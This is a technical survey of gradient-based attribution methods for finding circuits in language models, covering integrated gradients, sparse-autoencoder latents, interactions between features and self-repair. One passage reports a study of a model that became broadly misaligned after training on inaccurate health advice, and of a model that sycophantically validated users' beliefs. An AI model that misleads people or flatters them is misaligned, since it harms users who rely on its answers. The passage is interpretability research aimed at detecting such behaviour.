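Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching, and more faithful on many tasks. Both methods' circuits shared many components with hand-made reference circuits, so comparing overlap alone would have missed much of the difference. Circuits built from real activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both, which suggests some approximation error remained.

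The advantage doesn't carry over to every model. Arora and colleagues compare methods on Llama 3.1, a much larger model, using the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. They measure how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. Averaged over five tasks, plain edge attribution patching scored 0.08, EAP-IG 0.10, IG on activations 0.16, and random selection 0.74. All three gradient methods did almost perfectly on IOI and arithmetic. IG on activations fell behind mostly on two sets of science questions. The comparison leaves out conductance, so we don't know whether that more principled version would have done better.

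Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which needs no path. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function at their values on the current prompt. One backward pass then gives complete scores, provided that the researcher halves the gradient wherever two varying signals multiply each other. RelP also scored 0.08 on the benchmark. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, it beat IG on activations in almost all settings, although IG used ten backward passes. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Because RelP treats the attention weights as constants, it leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing them.

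Averaging fixes a defect of the plain gradient, and it helped in GPT-2 small, but on Llama 3.1 the plain gradient did as well or better with less compute. These results therefore don't favour averaging in general.

### How the baseline changes the scores

An IG score compares the actual state with a baseline, and it can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. However, a feature whose actual value equals its baseline value always scores zero, since x_i − x′_i is zero. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no credit even if the network relies on them.

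For internal features, the baseline is usually either zero or the activations on a second prompt. If the prompt is "The teachers" and the baseline comes from "The teacher", only features that differ between singular and plural can get a score. A baseline of zero also gives credit to features that are equally active on both prompts. Arora and colleagues use the second prompt when they have one and zero otherwise.

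The first term of the five-feature example, min(1, a + b), shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose both features are on in the actual state. If both are off at the baseline, the term rises by 1 and IG gives each feature 0.5. If the second prompt instead leaves b on and switches off only a, both features score zero. Feature b doesn't change, and a has no effect because b already holds the term at its maximum. In the term max(0, c + d − 1), a baseline that leaves d on raises c's score from 0.5 to 1. The model and its actual activations are the same in these cases.

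### How the path changes the scores

Many paths lead from a fixed baseline to the actual state. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 0 in the baseline and actual values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it determines the output and gets the full score of 1. If a researcher raises x₁ first and x₂ second, the output stays at 0 until x₂ begins to rise, so x₂ gets the full score. Raising x₂ first gives x₁ the full score. The scores add up to 1 on all three paths, so completeness is not a reason to choose one over another.

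One argument for the straight line is fairness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable in the function and have the same values. The line also has a longer history in economics, where the equivalent Aumann–Shapley method is used to divide a project's cost among its users. But Sarpong and Commey caution that each proof that singles out IG fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

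Fair treatment of interchangeable features also doesn't show that the states along the straight line are informative. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that for images these states are often uninformative, because the line adds broad shapes and fine noise at the same rate. Their path adds the broad structure first and produces cleaner maps of the important pixels, and its scores are still complete. But they say that neither path guarantees faithfulness, which has to be tested separately.

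### Scores for the five-feature example

The plain gradient misses a and b when all features are on, and c and d when all are off. IG avoids both failures by using the whole path. With the baseline at zero, all five features have the value α along the line, and the function becomes

F = min(1, 2α) + max(0, 2α − 1) + 0.6α

In the first half of the path, the first term has slope 1 in a and b, and the second term is flat. In the second half, the first term is flat, and the second has slope 1 in c and d. The slope in e is always 0.6.

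| Feature | Average slope | IG score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The scores add up to 2.6, as completeness requires. But the redundant features a and b now have the same scores as the jointly necessary features c and d. A researcher who wants three features will take e and any two of the other four. Every such set has a value of 1.6, the same value as the set chosen with the plain gradient. The best set, c and d with either a or b, has a value of 2.0 and leaves out e, the feature with the highest score.

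Shapley values, which come from game theory, give the same scores as IG here, although they use only states in which each feature is fully on or off. The partly active states on IG's path are therefore not the cause of these scores. To compute Shapley values, we switch on the features one at a time, record how much each one adds, and average over all possible orders. Feature a adds 1 if it comes before b and nothing if it comes after, so its average is 0.5. Feature c adds 1 only if it comes after d, so its average is also 0.5. Feature e always adds 0.6. A Shapley calculation normally takes far more compute than IG.

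No single ranking of the five features can give the right answer for every size of circuit. A ranking produces nested sets, in which the top three always include the top two. The best two features are e and either a or b, with a value of 1.6, but no best set of three contains e, so a ranking can be right for at most one of these sizes. Rankings fail here because one additive number per feature cannot represent that a is worth less when b is present, or that c is worth more when d is present.

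IG can also give unexpected scores on networks whose logic is known in advance. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of small text-reading networks by hand. In one task, the network must detect certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". In the input "aacb", the final "b" is necessary, but either "a" can complete the pair. Hao therefore expected scores for both a's and the "b", and none for the "c". None of the five methods tested, including IG with a zero baseline, always gave the expected explanations. Typical errors on this input were highlighting the "c" or missing one of the a's. IG did behave as expected on a simpler task, where the network only had to compare how many a's and b's it had read.

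### An impossibility theorem for additive scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from such scores. The theorem has three main premises:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline (or its average, if there are several baselines).
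- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- **A rich class of models.** The model may be any member of a class that can reproduce enough piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

IG satisfies the first two, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about.

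Suppose a user sees only the scores and wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The theorem implies that no rule for answering from the scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing across all the models in the class. The same is true if the user asks whether the output responds to the feature at all.

A case with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. The function f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another function, g, also starts at 0 but rises twice as fast to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at the same rate to 1 at x = 1. Both change by 1 in total, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small further increase in x raises f and lowers g. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a function like f or g can be one term of a larger sum. The plain gradient at x = 1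 is positive for f and negative for g. IG loses this information because it averages slopes along the whole path from the baseline, which is also how it corrects for saturation.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors on average, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. So although the theorem concerns the worst case, there is only limited reason to expect the method to be more reliable on real models.

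The theorem covers inference from the scores alone, but a researcher who has the model can also run it again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model many times. The theorem therefore doesn't count against using IG to choose candidates and then testing them by ablation. It also doesn't directly show that IG selects poor circuits, because it concerns small changes near the actual input, whereas ablation moves a feature to its replacement value.

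The five-feature example comes closer to showing that, and a similar argument applies. The purely additive function 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c + 0.5d + 0.6e has the same IG and Shapley scores as F. Its best three features are e and any two others, which have a value of 1.6, while the best three for F exclude e and have a value of 2.0. Nobody could tell from the scores which function produced them, but computing v(S) for the ten sets of three features would show which it was.

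## Gradient attribution over thousands of sparse features

When a model's SAEs have hundreds of thousands of latents, nobody can check every set of latents. Marks and colleagues therefore used gradients to find circuits made of latents, which they call sparse feature circuits.

### Splicing SAEs into a model

An SAE normally sits outside the model, which never uses the reconstruction, so the latents have no effect on the output. To give them one, Marks and colleagues replace the activation vector x with the sum

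x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here f_i is the activation of latent i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error. The sum equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same. But the latents are now part of the computation, so a researcher can change one and see how that affects the output.

The backward pass needs two adjustments. The error is x minus the SAE's reconstruction, so when f_i rises, the reconstruction rises and the error falls by the same amount. The two changes cancel, which would give every latent a slope of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute the latents' slopes. This alone would distort the slopes in earlier layers, because the gradient could reach them only through the SAE, so they also copy the gradient across the splice unchanged. For a task metric m, the slope for latent i is then

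∂m/∂f_i = ∇_x m · v_i

This is how steeply the metric rises when the activation vector moves in the latent's direction.

The error also gets a score, as a single node for the whole vector. Keeping it in the circuit shows how much of the behaviour the latents don't explain, which can be a lot. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, the model's performance dropped severely. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the error ranged from 6 per cent of the variance at the first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22. Those experiments held the error at its clean value while ablating latents, so some information from the clean prompt probably remained whichever latents were ablated.

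### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues compared gradient scores with exact effects on 30 prompts. The plain gradient was accurate for most latents, but its scores were too small in the earliest layers. IG with ten steps was clearly better there, so they used it for their circuits. They averaged each node's score over the prompts and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a cutoff in absolute value. They scored the edges between nodes similarly.

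On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 recovered most of Gemma-2-2B's. Recovering half the performance with neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because their circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues tested only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early nodes respond to particular words and the test prompts contained different words from those used to find the circuit.

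### Latents that are off on both prompts

A latent's gradient score is its slope times the change in its activation between two prompts, so a latent that is off on both scores zero whatever its slope. In the Gemma experiments, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents had nonzero scores on a given example.

This zero matches the result of activation patching exactly, since replacing zero with zero changes nothing. But it doesn't show what would happen if the latent were active. Suppose that in the five-feature example, a, c and e are on for the clean prompt, and all five features are off for the other prompt. F is then 1.6 on the clean prompt. Features b and d are off on both prompts, so both score zero. Switching on b on the clean prompt would add nothing, because a already holds the first term at its maximum, but switching on d would raise F to 2.6.

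The backward pass gives a gradient even for latents that are off, but multiplying it by their zero activation discards it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) say in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the gradient alone is best for finding latents that could cause an output, while the gradient times the activation is best for finding latents that did cause it. Ranking by the gradient alone is therefore the better way to find latents to switch on.

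Zero scores for inactive latents are harmless when explaining what produced the answer on a given prompt. They become a problem when ablating some latents switches others on, because the scores were computed with those others off.

### Latents that switch on after an intervention

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens from one layer to the next. Most of the experiments use TopK SAEs, which compute an encoder score for every latent, keep the k highest positive scores as activations and set the rest to zero. The main pair of SAEs, on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, has 32,768 latents per SAE and a k of 16. A latent's margin is how far its encoder score must move for the latent to enter or leave the top 16.

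When margins are small, a tiny change in the encoder scores can cause a large change in activations. Suppose the 16th-highest score is 1.00 and the 17th is 0.99. If an intervention raises the 17th by 0.02, that latent's activation jumps from 0 to 1.01, and the activation of the latent it displaces drops from 1.00 to 0.

Li zeroed one active latent at a time in the earlier layer and compared the actual changes in the next layer's latents with two gradient predictions. The usual prediction, an attribution graph, multiplies the slope of each encoder score by the change in the zeroed latent, but applies the result only to latents that were already on, so it misses every latent that turns on. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to all the encoder scores and then selects the top 16 again.

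Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing a single latent changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations on average. On the main pair, the attribution graph had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. The margin graph reduced the median error to 0.121.

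The size of the error depends on the SAE and the intervention. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise gradually from zero instead of jumping, the attribution graph's error was only 0.075. When Li reduced a latent by a tenth instead of zeroing it, both the attribution graph and the margin graph were accurate on every pair. When Li zeroed all 16 active latents of the main pair at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the attribution graph's 0.631. Averaging the slopes along the path before selecting again kept the error at 0.124 or less, so the slope at the starting point does not seem to be enough for large joint interventions.

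Better predictions of the latents did not give better predictions of the output. Li wrote the predicted latents back into the model on a subject–verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit gap with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the attribution graph, and 0.237 for a baseline that predicted no change.

The reconstruction error explains this result. When one latent replaces another near the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and the reconstruction error shifts to cancel the excess. Li's test held the error at its old value, so the excess remained. The newly active latents accounted for only 8 per cent of the true effect on the output. Much of the switching therefore seems to change how the SAE represents the activation but to change little in what the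 model computes. However, the test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, and Li leaves open whether the margin graph would lead to more faithful circuits.

### Mixtures that the model may never produce

Another problem with IG is that it uses activations that sparse latents may never have on real text. Halfway along the straight path to a baseline of zero, every active latent is at half strength. Halfway between the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", a latent for singular nouns and a latent for plural nouns would both be at half strength, although perhaps no real word activates both like this. The Gemma SAEs also set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so the lower part of a path to zero uses activations that the SAE can never output.

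The path is no more natural with an SAE than without one. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions, so if the error is interpolated in the same way, the halfway point is the average of the model's two activation vectors. The scores then depend on how later layers respond to averaged activations, which may never have occurred in training.

The harm seems limited for single latents, since IG came closer to the exact effects than the plain gradient did in the comparison by Marks and colleagues, though that comparison used only 30 prompts from one task. Search also creates unnatural states, because no prompt produces 100 chosen latents with all the others at their averages. But a researcher who measures v(S) wants to know what happens in that state, whereas IG uses its mixtures only as intermediate steps toward another state.

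### Credit split among several latents

SAEs may represent one concept with several latents, and larger SAEs tend to split a latent into several more specific ones. Suppose a concept adds 1.0 to the logit gap, and the cutoff for the circuit is 0.2. A single latent carrying the concept scores 1.0 and is included. If ten latents carry it equally, each scores 0.1 and is excluded, while an unrelated latent scoring 0.25 is included.

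The same thing can happen if each of the ten latents carries the whole concept on a different tenth of the prompts. Each latent then scores 1.0 when it is active but averages only 0.1 over the dataset.

Exact ablation of one latent at a time gives the same scores, so this is not an error in the gradient. If the effects add up, the cutoff also selects the right set, because the latent with a score of 0.25 has a larger effect than any one of the ten. But a reader of the circuit would conclude that the concept plays no part in the task, although removing all ten latents would have an effect of 1.0. Grouping related latents before applying the cutoff would fix this. First-order scores add up, so the group's score needs no extra runs, but the researcher has to know which latents belong together.

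Li found some evidence that SAEs often divide the same activations differently. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-70M from different random starting points, then tried to write each latent's direction in one SAE as a combination of directions from another. A single direction was enough for only about 20 per cent of the latents. So the number of latents that share the attribution for a concept may depend on which SAE the researcher uses.

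SAE size mattered little in one indirect check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* included a second set of SAEs, four times as large, in its Gemma experiments. If the larger SAEs had split latents into more prompt-specific ones, fewer latents should have recurred across the circuits for different prompts. Recurrence stayed about the same on two of the three tasks and dropped slightly on the third. However, recurrence doesn't measure how credit is distributed within a prompt.

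### Latents with nearly equal scores

The cutoff in Li's experiments is inside the SAE and determines which latents are active, whereas the cutoff on attribution scores determines which latents belong to the circuit. The attribution cutoff may separate latents with almost the same score. If the latents near the attribution cutoff score between 0.049 and 0.051, a 5 per cent error in each score is enough to change which of them are included.

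The cutoff is also a matter of judgement. Marks and colleagues chose it by hand to keep the circuits small enough to label. They used values between 0.073 and 0.5, depending on the model and sentence type.

Swapping one latent for another with nearly the same score does little harm if their effects are additive, but can do a lot if they interact. In the five-feature example, IG gives a score of 0.5 to each of a, b, c and d, and 0.6 to e. A researcher who wants four features will keep e and drop one of the four that are tied. Dropping a or b leaves the full value of 2.6, while dropping c or d reduces it to 1.6.

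In real models, different scoring methods select quite different circuit members. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP across five models and six tasks. On average, the two circuits for the same task shared only 16 per cent of the neurons that appeared in either. Yet they were about equally important, since removing either one lowered accuracy by about half of its original value, on top of the loss from removing random neurons. Near ties probably explain only part of the disagreement, because the methods also compute their slopes differently. But a circuit can clearly matter a great deal even when some of its members are dispensable.

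### How well gradients predict single interventions

The evidence for gradients is strong for single latents. The common alternative is to look for latents whose activity correlates with the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether such correlations predict the results of interventions. It used eleven tasks, from naming capitals to subtraction, and four models, each with an SAE at one layer.

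They compared the gradient with a linear probe, which uses ordinary prompts to estimate how much the log probability of the answer rises with a latent's strength at the final token. They then zeroed one latent at a time and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. The table shows how often each method was right, counting only ablations that changed the output.

| Model | Gradient correct (%) | Probe correct (%) |
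|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 |

The probe does worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts zero change for a latent that is active only at earlier tokens. The test also includes only ablations that have an effect, which excludes latents that were already off, so the gradient's high figures don't cover them.

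A probe can fail even when it reads the right token. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, so a probe gives it full credit, although changing it doesn't affect the output. Its gradient is correctly zero. Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts, no correlation computed from those prompts can determine the intervention's effect without further assumptions about the model.

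They also tested steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations. For small steps, the gradient's prediction matched the measured effect almost exactly. For steps scaled to the latent's highest observed activation, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the measured effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount.

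Picking the single most influential latent was harder. The gradient ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons. The importance statistic that had selected the candidates did so in three, and the probe did so in one.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, tested gradient scores on behaviour that is harder to define than a single correct answer. They had trained a model to give inaccurate health information, and it had become more broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of answers to prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers, with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer in each pair. Their SAEs typically have two million latents, far too many to steer with each one, so they used gradient scores to choose 100.

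For a latent with direction d_i, the score at one token of the prompt is

−(g · d_i)((a − ā) · d_i)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. They average this over the tokens and take the difference between the averages for the misaligned and aligned answers.

This method uses the length of the activation vector along the latent's direction, whereas Marks and colleagues use the latent's own activation. A latent can therefore get a nonzero score even when it is off. But two latents with nearly the same direction get nearly the same score, so the method may count the same effect twice instead of splitting it between them.

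They then steered with each of the 100 latents, and GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. One latent, associated with provocative language, had the highest attribution score in both experiments and steered most strongly towards both behaviours.

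These results support using gradients to narrow millions of latents down to a list worth testing. However, activation difference is a fairly easy method to beat, because it doesn't measure how a latent affects the output. Since Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with one latent at a time, we also can't tell whether the 100 latents have many separate effects or are mostly variants of a few.

### Tests on whole sets of latents

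Other experiments do intervene on many latents at once. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender alone. They used attribution to find a circuit of 67 latents for this classifier in Pythia-70M. They then looked at what each latent responded to and zeroed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

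On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for the profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. The share of the classifier's answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. Zeroing the same number of random latents changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that attribution can find a set of latents whose joint removal has the intended effect. The same procedure removed most of the dependence on gender in Gemma-2-2B, but accuracy for the profession reached only 76.0 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data then raised it to 95.0 per cent.

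Guo and colleagues used each of several methods to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set as a group on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the probe, for every model and task. They also had larger average effects than the sets chosen by the importance statistic on three of the four models, but not on Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

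The Gemma circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* were larger, averaging 226 latents. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated the model's accuracy on addition and reduced it by 55 to 72 per cent on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. On IOI, however, removing the 256 latents that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, apparently because the latents that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

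So sets chosen by gradient beat random sets, and usually beat sets chosen by correlation. None of these experiments compares them with the best set of the same size, or with a set found by search. The experiments also mostly measure the damage from removing a set, not its kept-set value v(S), and the two tests can select different features. In the five-feature example, removing a, b and c lowers the value by 2.0, the largest drop from removing any three features, but keeping only those three gives a value of 1.0. One of the best sets of three to keep is a, c and d, which has a value of 2.0. Removing that set lowers the value by only 1.0, because b substitutes for a.

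## Features that matter only together

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In the five-feature example, a adds 1 when b is absent but nothing when b is present. To measure an interaction, a researcher needs the task metric in four states: with both features, without the first, without the second, and without either. Ablating features one at a time doesn't test the state without either.

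### Measuring an interaction

The interaction of features i and j is

I(i, j) = v(D) − v(D∖{i}) − v(D∖{j}) + v(D∖{i, j})

This is a second difference, because it is also the difference between two losses:

I(i, j) = [v(D) − v(D∖{i})] − [v(D∖{j}) − v(D∖{i, j})]

The first bracket is the loss from removing i while j is present, and the second is the loss from removing i after j has been removed. If the two losses are equal, the features don't interact. The interaction is negative if i contributes less when j is present, as with redundant features, and positive if i contributes more, as with jointly necessary features.

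In the five-feature example, the two interacting pairs have opposite signs:

- **a and b:** 2.6 − 2.6 − 2.6 + 1.6 = −1
- **c and d:** 2.6 − 1.6 − 1.6 + 1.6 = +1

The other eight pairs have an interaction of 0. Since each feature is either 0 or 1, we can rewrite the function so that the interactions appear as coefficients:

F = a + b − ab + cd + 0.6e

This gives the right value for all 32 possible sets.

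The definition extends to a set T of any size. The researcher removes every possible part R of T from the full model and adds up the resulting values, with a plus sign if R has an even number of features and a minus sign if it has an odd number:

I(T) = Σ_{R⊆T} (−1)^{|R|} v(D∖R)

For three features, this equals the interaction of two of them with the third present, minus their interaction with the third removed.

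The signs are harder to interpret for three features. Suppose that a, b and a new feature g are all redundant, so that the first term becomes min(1, a + b + g). In the full model, removing any two of them changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0. Once g is removed, a and b have an interaction of −1 again. The triple interaction is therefore 0 − (−1) = +1. Three jointly necessary features also have a triple interaction of +1, so the two cases can't be distinguished by this number alone. Testing every pair in the full model would also miss the three-way redundancy.

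### Why removing features reverses the comparison

Researchers often test for interactions by comparing the effect of a joint ablation with the sum of the separate effects. If L(R) = v(D) − v(D∖R) is the loss from removing the set R, the definition above gives

L({i, j}) = L({i}) + L({j}) − I(i, j)

Because of the minus sign, the joint loss of redundant features is larger than the sum of their separate losses, while that of jointly necessary features is smaller. The reverse is true of gains, which are measured by starting with every feature off and turning features on. The table shows both comparisons for the example.

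| Pair | Interaction | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c, d | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, e | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is a sign of overlap only when the effects are gains from adding features. When features are removed, the same pattern can appear because they work together. Removing either c or d destroys their whole term, so removing the other has no further effect.

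*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of SAE latents, each with one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In most triplets, all three latents were related to the same biological process. Kendiukhov ablated the latents in each triplet singly, in pairs and all three together in 200 cells, and measured the effects on latents at layer 17.

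The eight triplets gave 5,000 measurements. In 94.1 per cent of them, ablating all three latents together had a smaller effect than the sum of the three separate effects, and it had a larger effect in only seven. On average, the joint effect was 0.59 times the sum for triplets and 0.74 times the sum for pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no circuits that need several of these features at once.

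For latents that can substitute for each other, though, the joint effect should be larger than the sum of the individual effects. A smaller joint effect fits jointly necessary features better. It also fits a chain in which the latent at layer 0 feeds the one at layer 5, which feeds the one at layer 11, because removing one link already breaks the chain and removing a second does little more. Kendiukhov also found that ablating the third latent added almost nothing once the first two were gone, whereas it would have had the largest effect if the three were substitutes.

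Latents in a chain may carry much of the same information, so they could be redundant in that sense. But the results don't show that if one were removed, another would compensate for it.

The measurements don't establish joint necessity either, partly because they compare absolute effects. If one ablation raises a later latent by 1 and another lowers it by 1, ablating both has an effect of 0, while the separate absolute effects sum to 2, even if the two ablations don't interact.

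The unit of measurement may also matter. Kendiukhov reports effects as Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose this is the standard deviation of the change across cells, and three latents have equal, additive effects that vary independently between cells. Removing all three then triples the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by √3. The joint d is therefore 1/√3, or 0.58, times the sum of the separate d values. For two latents, the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. These ratios are close to the reported 0.59 and 0.74, so the study may have found no interaction.

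### Self-repair

Features can be redundant because later parts of the model change their output to compensate when an earlier part is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It differs slightly from the redundancy of a and b, neither of which changes when the other is removed.

The best-studied case is the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads known as name-movers copy the right name into the answer. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit gap between the right name and the other name in the sentence fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the gap before and after the removal.

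| Heads | Intact model | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Removing the name-movers takes 2.52 away from the gap, and the other heads restore about nine-tenths of that. Only half of the restored amount comes from the eight backup heads that earlier work had identified. The rest comes from other heads, which lowered the gap before the removal and raise it afterwards. At least one of these is known to work against the right name in the intact model, and it may have less to counteract once the name-movers are gone.

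To test whether the backups cause some of the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The gap fell by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution also grows gradually as the researchers remove more of the name-movers' output.

Part of self-repair could be a side effect of normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer, so removing a large contribution makes the others relatively larger. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their original values, the backups retained about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of that growth.

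Single ablations underestimate the importance of the backups as well as the name-movers, because a backup contributes little while the name-movers are working. Removing the name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as the formula predicts for redundant features.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always find a backup. Their proof uses the same function as the term a + b − ab. Suppose we give the five-feature example a sixth feature that has no effect on F. With every feature on, this feature and b have the same activation, the same slope of 0 and the same ablation effect of 0, so any score calculated from these three quantities is the same for both. But after we remove a, removing b lowers F by 1, while removing the sixth feature still doesn't change F.

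### Measuring features again after a removal

The proof suggests a way to find backups, which Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation:

1. Choose a primary set of components whose backups are of interest.
2. Ablate each of the other components in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove the primary set, ablate each of the other components again, and measure how much the output changes from this new state.
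4. Rank the components by how much their effect has grown.

If the primary set contains only a, the loss from removing b grows by exactly −I(a, b). For a larger primary set, the change in a component's effect combines all its interactions with any part of that set. The researcher gets this total without testing each interaction separately, but positive and negative interactions can cancel. The method needs two runs for each remaining component, plus two shared runs. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, that is 284 runs over the prompts.

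Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backups above the other heads. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | Intact | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.65 |
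| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.58 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.67 |
| Exact single ablation | Name-movers removed | 0.76 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.94 |
| Change in AtP\* score | Both | 0.94 |

In the intact model, exact ablation does no better than most of the gradient methods. But when Gong and colleagues compared AtP\* scores before and after the removal, gradients found the backups almost as well as exact ablations did. So the main problem is measuring only the intact model, and taking a gradient in a second state can largely solve it.

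The result depends on choosing the right primary set. Gong and colleagues also tried sixteen other sets of three heads, matched to the name-movers in depth and in how much removing them changed the output. With these sets, the average AUC fell to about 0.40. The method therefore helps to complete a circuit that researchers already partly know.

Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The scores agreed with a direct measure of self-repair in eleven of twelve tests on several kinds of attention head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose completed known circuits better than random heads did.

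### How additive SAE latents are

Self-repair among attention heads shows that strong interactions exist, but not how common they are among SAE latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures this by removing many random sets of latents and checking how well an additive model predicts the results.

An additive model gives each latent a fixed value θ_i and predicts v(S) by adding up the values of the latents in S:

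A(S) = θ_0 + Σ_{i∈S} θ_i

Ma and colleagues take the additive model that fits best over all possible sets. Their measure, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in the task metric that it fails to explain:

SAR₁ = average of (v(S) − A(S))² / variance of v(S)

SAR₁ is 0 if the latents don't interact. In the five-feature example, the best additive model gives 0.5 to each of a, b, c and d, and 0.6 to e, the same as the IG scores and Shapley values. This model explains 73 per cent of the variance, so SAR₁ is the remaining 27 per cent.

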